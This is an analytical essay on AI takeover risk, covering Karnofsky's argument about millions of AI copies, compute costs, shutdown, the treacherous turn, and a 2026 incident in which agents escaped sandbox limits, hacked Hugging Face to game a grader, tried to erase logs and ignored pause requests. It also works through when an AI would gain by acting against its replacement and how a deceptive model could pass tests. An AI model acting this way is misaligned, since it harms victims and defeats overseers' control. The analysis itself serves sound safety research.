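The first human-level AI may well be expensive to run, because developers increasingly get better results by letting a model do more computing on each request. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if performance depends on this, each copy needs more hardware and fewer can run at once. The best system might need many orders of magnitude more computing than weaker ones. But the shortage might not last long. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a system that was a hundred times too expensive to copy widely would become cheap enough in a little over two years.

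Training runs have also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach $10^{30}$ operations around 2030, earlier than in Karnofsky's scenario, which puts it at 2036. Spending would have to keep rising steeply for that to happen.

Counting a company's chips gives a larger number than the Grok 4 calculation, because a company owns far more computing power than it puts into one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so if each copy needs $10^{14}$, these chips could in theory have run 17 million copies. In practice, chips run well below their maximum speed, and OpenAI also needed its chips for research, training and serving about a billion users.

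Judging by prices, the number of copies would probably be smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy test cost about $11 an hour. At that price, one copy running continuously costs about $96,000 a year, and 160,000 copies cost about $15 billion, which a large technology company could afford. Karnofsky's 320 million copies would cost about $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. Running costs would have to fall a long way to make that many affordable, although on Epoch's figures they may well do so.

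Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed. But the forecast is about superintelligent AI and assumes large efficiency gains before then, so it offers little support for an argument about human-level systems.

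### What extra copies add

Having many copies of a system helps most with work that divides into many separate attempts. If one copy has probability $p$ of finding a way into a network and $n$ copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, at least one of 5,000 copies would succeed more than 99% of the time. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. Extra copies also help less where success is hard to check, and they don't help at all if $p$ is zero.

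Existing models have uneven abilities, unlike the workers Karnofsky imagines, who have no serious gaps. If a model has poor judgement, a million copies of it will too.

Large organisations also run into limits that have little to do with their members' skill. A company that hired a million researchers in a year would have to divide up the work, prevent duplication, and then wait for factories, clinical trials and regulators. Some AI copies could manage others, and much research is easy to divide, so these limits are reasons to expect delay but don't show that the numbers would be useless.

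### From many copies to an army

The AI copies Karnofsky describes start out as property, running on other people's computers. To defeat humanity, they have to get money, human helpers, a place where nobody can switch them off, and weapons. Some of these steps depend much more than others on the copies acting together against people.

| Step | How the copies might manage it | Coordination needed |
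|---|---|---|
| Income | Trading, research, software | Little, since owners want them to earn money, and a few copies could divert some of it |
| Human allies | Persuasion, payment, threats, promises of good treatment later | Little, since one copy can recruit |
| A rented base | Allies rent servers and buildings in their own names | Some |
| A hidden base on a company's servers | Faked records make the copies appear to be doing their jobs | A great deal, including from any AI that checks the records |
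| Military equipment | Factories, robots with back doors, control of other people's weapons | A great deal, including across rival companies and states |

The most plausible step is earning income. A system that does a highly paid person's work for $11 an hour would make its owner rich, and the owner would have a strong incentive to run more copies. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives a worked example of why the returns could increase with scale. More computing makes it possible to run more copies and to make each copy more efficient, so in the example a model trained with twice the computation of another produces four times the output.

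Copies that wanted to expand beyond their owner's hardware would have to outbid other customers for computing power, which they could do only if their work was worth more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Very little of the rest is idle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

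Karnofsky suggests that the copies could design biological weapons, build robots in quantity, or break into enough computer systems to disable most of the other side's equipment. All this takes a large workforce that keeps its purpose secret, so a rich owner alone would not be enough. It would also be far easier if the AI systems working for the defenders changed sides.

The argument depends largely on that last condition. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each can use its own to stop anybody else's. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power fails if the AI systems share aims with each other that they don't share with humans, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI against the total strength of people. The reply is sound given that premise, but without it most of the 320 million copies are on the human side and the defenders outnumber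 the attackers.

Karnofsky says little about how coordination would arise, beyond noting that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. Communication is the easy part, and Platformer reports that OpenAI agents worked together in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It is harder to explain why AI systems would pursue the same goal. Copies of one model have the same training and can predict each other well, which makes agreement easier. But a copy instructed to guard a company's accounts may report a copy that tries to rob them, and rival companies train different models. Coordination within one developer's fleet is therefore considerably more likely than coordination across the world, but Karnofsky's last step works much better with worldwide coordination.

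### Switching them off

People can disconnect the servers that AI systems run on, an advantage they would not have over a human army of the same size. Karnofsky compares the copies to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. The comparison shows that attackers don't need bodies to do harm, but it leaves out this advantage, because people on another planet would have their own power supply.

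He accepts that shutdown would make things harder for the AI systems, and that if their hostility became obvious, people could greatly reduce their numbers by attacking a few places where most of the servers are. So in his main scenario the copies hide their hostility. They behave well, spread through the economy and wait, like a population that avoids an uprising until it has a real chance of winning. Meanwhile some of them set up what he calls an "AI headquarters" on property that officially belongs to human allies, or under the protection of a government that has made a deal with them.

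In his other scenario, people are cautious and run only a few human-level systems. This leaves a large amount of computing power that such a system could use, which the researcher Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder. A single AI could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself, recruit helpers and earn money to rent more servers. From the outside, the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm.

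By a rough calculation, copies could hide only in numbers much too small to outnumber humanity. On Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy uses, 100,000 copies need at least 10,000 H100s. That many chips would draw about 16 megawatts, going by Epoch AI's figures for the New Carlisle data centre, which has 1.1 gigawatts of power for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. They would make up under a thousandth of the AI computing that existed at the end of 2025, and a firm with a plausible business could rent them. But 320 million copies would need about 50 gigawatts and 32 million H100s, two to three times all the AI computing in the world at that time. A population large enough to outnumber humanity would be easy to detect, and the owners of the machines it ran on could turn them off.

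The objection that people could shut the systems down holds for a large population that has revealed its aims, and for a small one that would need greater numbers to be dangerous. It is weaker for a large population that appears loyal, because nobody has a reason to switch it off until late, and by then hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on it. Turning everything off would do serious damage, and a government might hesitate for days if the evidence were ambiguous.

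Some evidence suggests that people would be slow to respond. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran exercises in which participants responded to an AI escaping control at a leading developer. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* concludes that monitoring and response lag well behind what current models can do. Such exercises test people's preparations and cannot show that an AI would win.

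Rivalry between states could make shutdown harder still. Karnofsky's 2036 scenario begins with a company that puts its copies to work on research and profit, but a government that thought human-level AI would decide its future might take over the project and put it to military use. It would probably then build secret, fortified sites with their own power, to keep out spies and survive missile strikes. A disloyal AI could use such a site as a well-protected base without having to build it. On the other hand, each state would have strong reason to watch the other's systems for signs of trouble, and two rival fleets of AIs would be less likely to cooperate.

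### Whether the systems are able enough

So far the argument has taken human-level ability for granted. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, asked whether actual language models had the abilities that earlier writers thought an AI would need to take over the world. He listed six such abilities, $C_1$ to $C_6$, and added dangerous goals, $C_7$. He expressed the risk as

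$$R = P_T(C_1,\dots,C_6) \times P_K(C_7),$$

where $P_T$ is the probability that the AI could take over and $P_K$ the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results. Copying belongs to the first ability, intelligence amplification, by which Baum means that a system increases its own mental powers, whether by rewriting its code, getting more computing or multiplying.

He concluded that $P_T$ was low, perhaps very low. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but much of the evidence has changed.

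| Characteristic | Baum's assessment in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Works in a few narrow fields, while people drive progress | Agents do a growing share of the work at AI companies, often with human help |
| Strategizing | Poor even at basic planning | Attacks lasting many hours without help, but with nobody defending |
| Social manipulation | Some ability to deceive | More persuasive than champion debaters, but untested on dangerous requests |
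| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Takes over test networks by itself |
| Technology research | A tool for human researchers | A larger contribution, still mostly alongside people |
| Economic productivity | Uncertain, with developers losing money | Rapidly growing revenue at the leading developers |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear | Unclear |

The largest change is in hacking. Baum thought models would need further abilities to go from helping with cyber operations to conducting them alone, and models have since acquired those abilities, at least in simulations. The change in research is smaller. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Its data also show that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling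 about every month. This measures how heavily the researchers rely on the agents, not whether the agents could do the work without them.

Baum considered strategizing arguably the most important ability. As an example of AI failing at it, he cited GPT-4, which could not reliably write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy took far more strategizing than that, which weakens his conclusion that takeover is out of reach. However, his definition of strategizing includes reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition, and no published test has shown a model doing this over months. His conclusion therefore still looks right for existing systems, but by a smaller margin.

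He also thought that deep learning, the method behind these models, probably had fundamental limits, and cited a projection that high-quality training text would run out by 2026, but progress has continued. He treated his own opinion as one among several and advised governments to watch the abilities on his list for warning signs, naming a halt to development as one possible response. By that standard, AI's ability to hack is already a warning sign.

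Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made the bolder claim that AI firms were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity. It based this partly on signs that progress was slowing and partly on there being "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Neither reason has held up well, given the rapid growth in AI's hacking ability and the engineering that agents did unaided in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

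A third piece of evidence has held up better. In a survey cited by Brookings, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. No result since then has refuted them, because no system has reached human level in every area. But the researchers were judging only one route to general intelligence, and the dangers of systems with uneven abilities don't depend on whether they reach it.

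Both replies concern when Karnofsky's premise will come true. Neither touches his claim about what would follow if it did.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, dispute that claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to modify one's environment. Humans today have nearly the same biology as their prehistoric ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. They argue that a rise in AI capability leads to a loss of control only if the AI also gains power, which people can prevent. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument doesn't depend on those capabilities staying limited.

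They propose familiar engineering methods for keeping power away from capable systems. A system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, its important actions are reversible, and auditors check it before and during use. These measures would not change the number of copies in Karnofsky's argument, but they would block the later steps. Three hundred million copies could still give advice, but they could not move money, rent servers or send instructions to a factory.

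Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, even though models had become much better at hacking. This supports the distinction only modestly, because the poll covers just a few months and would probably miss attacks on companies and governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could recruit many allies. They predict that it will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues does not refute this, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. Their prediction remains untested, but even if they are right, the AI copies Karnofsky describes could pay people to help them.

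Whether people will withhold power from AI depends on their incentives. Karnofsky expects them to hand it over, because AI that runs companies, vehicles and drones will be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour control, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly errors. Experience with self-driving cars supports them, as Waymo, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, has also been the most successful. They give social media as a counterexample, since competition there pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendation systems and regulators reacted slowly. They also exclude military AI, so their case does not cover the part of Karnofsky's argument about weapons.

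Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. One of their main reasons is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that behaved badly would fail early. This is a convincing answer to the worry about an AI that misunderstands its instructions. But Karnofsky's copies behave well so that people will trust them, and they would pass these early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve by testing models, examining their internals and using other AI to detect deception. Their reply to the copies argument therefore works only if testers can catch a deceptive system before it has gained much power.

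## Whether harmful behaviour appears before a system can hide it

Testers are much more likely to catch an AI system with bad aims if it misbehaves before it becomes good at hiding it. Two predictions from about a decade ago contradict each other on whether this will happen.

### The turn and the stumble

Bostrom's treacherous turn would come without warning, because the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides this into three stages. At first the AI can do only simple tasks, so it doesn't matter if its values differ slightly from ours. At an intermediate level it realises that its values differ, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can pretend to share ours. At a high level it takes control and stops pretending.

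LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why a weak AI would cooperate. The first is to avoid giving its programmers cause to change it. The second, which would apply even if nobody were watching, is that a weak agent gets more by trading with others than by fighting them, while a strong one may do better by taking what it wants. An AI that cooperates for the second reason isn't deceiving anyone, so a test for deception would find nothing, but it would still stop cooperating once it became strong.

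The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed, arguing in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that learning human values is much easier for a system with limited computing power than learning to fake them. He reasoned that keeping up lies quickly gets complicated, and that people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely. In his review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel accepted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying AI systems below human level to find out when such turns occur.

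Goertzel didn't name his view, so Baum and colleagues called it the sordid stumble. They defined it as the claim that an AI without desirable values will reveal this before it can convince people it has them. People could then correct it or turn it off while that was still easy.

Baum and colleagues also worked out how the disagreement affects the overall risk. In their model, the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities, one of which, $P_3$, is the chance that people fail to contain the AI before it gains a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who gives Bostrom's view weight $w$ would use

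$$P_3 = w\,P_{3B} + (1-w)\,P_{3G},$$

where $P_{3B}$ is the chance of failure if Bostrom is right and $P_{3G}$ the chance if Goertzel is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these are 90% and 10%. The risk of catastrophe would then be nine times higher for someone who fully accepted Bostrom's view than for someone who fully accepted Goertzel's, even if they agreed about everything else.

### What each prediction assumes

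| | Treacherous turn | Sordid stumble |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The system gives up a gain now for a larger one much later | The system acts on its aims when it gets the opportunity |
| Self-knowledge | It knows that its aims differ from its developers' and that they would correct it | It misbehaves before it learns that people object |
| Order of skills | It can deceive people before it does anything alarming | It does something alarming before it can deceive people |

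Goertzel's argument requires that the system's teachers have taught it human values consistently and thoroughly, through its dealings with people, and that it has little computing power to spare. He allowed that the argument might hold for some designs and not others. He was inclined to set aside systems based purely on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward, because he thought they were too inefficient to learn complex human values.

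Today's models don't fit these conditions well. They learn first from human writing, as Goertzel might have wished, but developers then use a great deal of reinforcement learning, much of which rewards finishing a task. A related argument on LessWrong is that many tasks reward a system for being more capable, while few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has. Training could therefore improve an AI's abilities faster than its values.

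The argument that lies get complicated is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any system with gaps in its abilities. A model that talks to millions of people has millions of chances to contradict itself. But Goertzel may have overestimated how much lying is necessary. An AI that wants people to trust it can do its job honestly nearly all the time and need only conceal what it would do if it had more power, which most users will never ask about.

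Whether early harmful behaviour serves as a useful warning also depends on how closely people are watching. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI with little skill at deception could still deceive people who weren't trying hard to notice.

### Why a weak system might act early

A system might also act early even if it could hide its aims. Sotala argues that an AI may do this because a rival could act first, and the same reasoning applies to a system that expects its developers to replace it or shut it down.

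Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success if it acts now and would have a 50% chance in a year, but there is a 95% chance that its developers will replace it first. Its chance of success if it waits is

$$(1-0.95)\times 0.50 = 0.025,$$

or 2.5%, so acting now is twice as good. More generally, if $p_0$ is the chance of success now, $p_1$ the chance later and $r$ the chance of replacement in between, acting now is better when $p_0 > (1-r)\,p_1$. With success rates of 5% and 50%, replacement has to be more than 90% likely. That is realistic for a commercial model, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra within 2026.

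So far failure has cost the AI nothing. Count success as 1 and quiet replacement as 0, and let a failed attempt cost $c$. Acting now is better only if

$$0.05 - 0.95c > 0.05\,(0.50 - 0.50c),$$

which means that $c$ must be below about 0.027. If failing costs even 3% as much as succeeding would gain, the AI should wait. The result is so sensitive because an AI that acts now will fail 19 times out of 20, while one that waits will probably never make an attempt.

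How much an AI would lose from a failed early attempt depends on what it wants. If it cares only about its own survival and expects to be replaced anyway, it has almost nothing to lose. If it wants some result in the world, a failed attempt could make that result less likely, because developers would look for the same aim in its successors and try to remove it. A patient AI might prefer to let a similar successor try later. Early action is therefore most likely from systems that expect to disappear and don't expect later models to share their aims.

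An AI's first hostile act may also have a smaller goal than taking over the world. Sotala suggests it might only try to reach a position where it can act more freely and resist takeover attempts by stronger AIs. That is easier than taking over the world, so $p_0$ would be higher.

Turchin and Denkenberger place the treacherous turn in their "young AI" stage. After the turn comes a "jailed" period, when the AI has rebelled but not escaped, and then a "hidden" one, when it has escaped onto the internet but is too weak to take over. Their account supports the idea that the turn comes early, but not that the system is weak in the ordinary sense, because their young AI is already more capable than most people and is weak only compared with humanity as a whole.

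A 5% chance of success is a poor gamble for an AI but a serious risk to everyone else. If twenty such systems tried independently, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people would be on their guard after the first failure if they noticed it and understood what it meant.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Goertzel had proposed studying treacherous turns in systems below human level. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI got something like that study by accident.

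OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, and had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for what followed was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents running on this model to work separately and without internet access, but they set up a message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report adds that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

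METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

They did this to score better on a test called ExploitGym. Each task has a secret answer that an agent is supposed to obtain by exploiting a software flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the answer by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Some therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check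 and the attacks earned them no points.

METR's view that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked fits this account. Hugging Face's engineers similarly concluded that the agent was not malicious. One of them, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The agents did something alarming while they were still bad at hiding it, which matches the sordid stumble. OpenAI found that some had tried to erase or alter their records so that the automated grader would not notice the cheating. They discussed this openly in their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, which engineers can read. None of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on, and there was little sign that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers.

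The agents' awareness of their own misconduct fits the idea of a stumble less well. In a stumble, the AI misbehaves because it has not yet learned that people object, but several of these agents had learned this. One noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then went back to looking for a solution. Another paused over its doubts but resumed after a different agent posted permission to continue and a six-minute deadline. Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel described an AI that continues after writing down that it knows its conduct is wrong.

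Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Karnofsky's argument about large numbers of copies left open how the copies would come to cooperate. Here hundreds of agents divided up the work because sharing discoveries helped with a test, without any common plan against people. But their cooperation was unreliable. The agents, which all came from one company, got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and disagreed about what was acceptable.

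### Bad aims, test scores and badly configured tests

An AI can break into a real organisation because it has a harmful aim of its own, because it is pursuing a high score, or because someone configured a test badly. The damage to the victim may be the same in each case, but only a harmful aim of its own would give the AI a reason to hide and wait.

Misconfiguration played a large part in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Mythos 5 made a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Even an obedient model can attack the wrong target if a test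 is misconfigured, so these cases are weak evidence about the models' goals and better evidence that skilled people misconfigure tests.

The Hugging Face break-in involved security failures, but training had also inclined the agents to misbehave. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that serious cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original instead, and received a reward for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased during training.

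This counts as misalignment, since OpenAI didn't intend the models to prioritise a score over the limits of their task. But the goal is still very different from the one Bostrom had in mind. An agent whose goal is to pass a test has no use for power once the test is over, and no reason to behave well for a year while it waits for a better opportunity. The agents came closest to Bostrom's account when some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. They were acquiring power for later use, though over days rather than years.

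The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on simulated trials in which AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking and watched whether models kept to the targets they had permission to attack. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The more capable model went out of bounds over four times as often, when one would expect the opposite if good values improved along with abilities. However, these figures count completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker, so it may have succeeded at something the older model also tried.

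OpenAI saw a similar problem in the next version. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public evidence doesn't show whether it was pursuing a score, misunderstanding its limits or doing something else. None of these systems controlled weapons, but a habit of exceeding limits would matter far more in one that did.

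*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides losses of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss causes great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" loss, such as human extinction, is permanent. The Hugging Face break-in was probably a deviation, since it lasted days and did limited damage. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people may miss early warnings, or raise the alarm over minor events so often that others stop listening. They also expect pure malfunctions to continue even if researchers solve alignment, so incidents like Anthropic's would not disappear with better-behaved models.

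### What the warnings changed

The earliest warnings changed very little. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- On 8 May, an agent with an impossible training task tried to get around its internet restrictions and failed.
- In late May, after other agents had succeeded, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
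- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, OpenAI took it offline and closed the routes it knew about. The people in charge did not realise how important the message board was.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. The agents had a new message board by the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

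These stumbles were visible for two months but did not prevent the break-in. Most people who saw them treated them as a security fault to repair and did not ask why the models kept looking for another way out. OpenAI took a week to connect even the successful attack to its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

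OpenAI had software that reads models' chains of thought and raises an alarm, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing, but the company responsible made this estimate with hindsight. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and June and most of the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

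The company reacted much more strongly after another firm was harmed. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It now monitors the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

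These measures did not end the problem. On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large training run restarted, an agent in another run got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents probed American government websites. Days later, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

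Shelving a finished product and stopping a large training run are both expensive, so OpenAI's pauses were more than a gesture. But they were voluntary, OpenAI decides when it is safe to resume, and its competitors are not bound by them. They were also short, as AISI had published its results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December. The record so far suggests that developers will slow down for weeks or months after a public failure, but may not slow down at all for the less obvious warning signs that precede one.

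### Failures that nobody has found

We know about all of these incidents because somebody detected them. If another model had bad aims and hid them successfully, the public record of 2026 would look the same. The record is therefore evidence that some systems have been caught behaving harmfully, but not that every system with bad aims would be.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives the best reason to doubt that harmful behaviour will appear before a system can hide it. The researchers trained models to consult written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction, before they acted. In OpenAI's model o3, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief itself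 reduced covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this belief.

This limits how much a clean test result can show. Suppose a model with hidden aims recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but reveals its aims in the rest. It would pass ten tests in a row about 35% of the time, while an honest model would always pass. Ten clean results would therefore reduce the odds that the model is hiding something to only about a third of what they were. The odds would fall even less if the ten tests were similar, because a model that recognised one would probably recognise them all.

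The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew they were in a test, and they behaved worse because they thought constantly about the grader. The two findings are compatible because a model that simply tries to score well will be careful in a safety test, which rewards restraint, and reckless in a hacking test, which rewards results. Its developers would then see good behaviour in safety tests and harmful behaviour elsewhere, much as in a treacherous turn, even though the model had no long-term plan and no wish to deceive anyone.

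Developers can get around this problem by reading a model's chain of thought, as long as the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI says it has corrected the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed, and it is now training models to stop when a task is impossible. But if developers train away only the misconduct their monitors detect, misconduct that models don't write down may remain.

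## Where AI is already built into weapons and targeting

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to work out how to get into another company's machines, whereas the makers of an attack drone have already connected its software to an engine and a warhead. With that much access, the software needs very little skill to kill someone. Most of the AI in today's drones is narrow and can do little more than pick out a truck in video and fly towards it.

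Armies and their suppliers often describe new weapons as more advanced than they are, so it is important to distinguish systems already used in operations from those on trial and those only planned. In 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt presented Grom, a large combat drone that was supposed to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the American think tank CSIS, found no public evidence that such a swarm had reached the battlefield. Grom was still in development in 2024, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

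### Autonomy in weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Terminal guidance steers a drone or missile over the last stretch of its flight, usually towards a target a person has picked.

Military writers also classify weapons by people's role in the decision "loop". With a person in the loop, a weapon attacks only what somebody has approved. With a person on the loop, it attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody steps in after launch. These labels fit single decisions better than whole weapons. For example, a soldier who picks out a tank and hands the drone over to terminal guidance is in the loop for the choice of target. But if jamming then cuts the radio link, nobody can call off the attack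 when an ambulance pulls up beside the tank.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that "autonomous weapon" should also cover software that commands other weapons. By that definition, a program that assigned targets to a hundred ordinary missiles and launched them would be an autonomous weapon, even though none of the missiles selected its own target. This seems right, because it matters to the people under attack whether a human chose the targets, but not which computer the software runs on.

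Weapons could select their own targets long before modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to react. Israel's Harpy, which is over thirty years old, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that can wait in the air for a target. It circles over an area until it picks up an enemy radar's signal, then dives into the radar. Both weapons look for something distinctive, such as a fast object heading for the ship or a particular kind of radio signal. Image recognition lets a weapon look for much less distinctive things, such as a truck or a person, and it can run on cheap commercial parts.

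### The targeting cycle, step by step

The first step is to find possible targets, where AI mainly saves labour. Armies collect far more video, sound and text than people can go through. Ukraine's Zvook system listens for drones with microphones. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, each station costs about $500, identifies drones up to 4.8 kilometres away, and passes the result within 12 seconds to Delta, the digital map that Ukrainian units share. Another program, Griselda, transcribes intercepted Russian calls and picks out useful details. Its founder, who has a commercial interest in the program, estimates that it replaces 99% of the human labour. Operators then send drones to check the places it flags.

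Next, a person or a program has to identify what the sensors have found. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 and based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes software that detects, classifies and follows objects. The software's recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, can tell infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks apart. Both armies use inflatable tanks and other decoys, so engineers have to keep retraining the software on new footage. The operator usually decides whether the software is right, and has to judge things the camera can't show, such as whose truck it is.

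Tracking means following the target until a weapon arrives, and one machine may have to hand this task to another. The Russian company ZALA Aero makes both reconnaissance drones and the Lancet, a loitering munition. A reconnaissance drone spots a possible target and sends video to a ground station. The station's crew select the target, and the station sends the target's coordinates and picture to the Lancet. Bondar concludes that people still make the decisions in this chain, while the software makes the handover quick and accurate.

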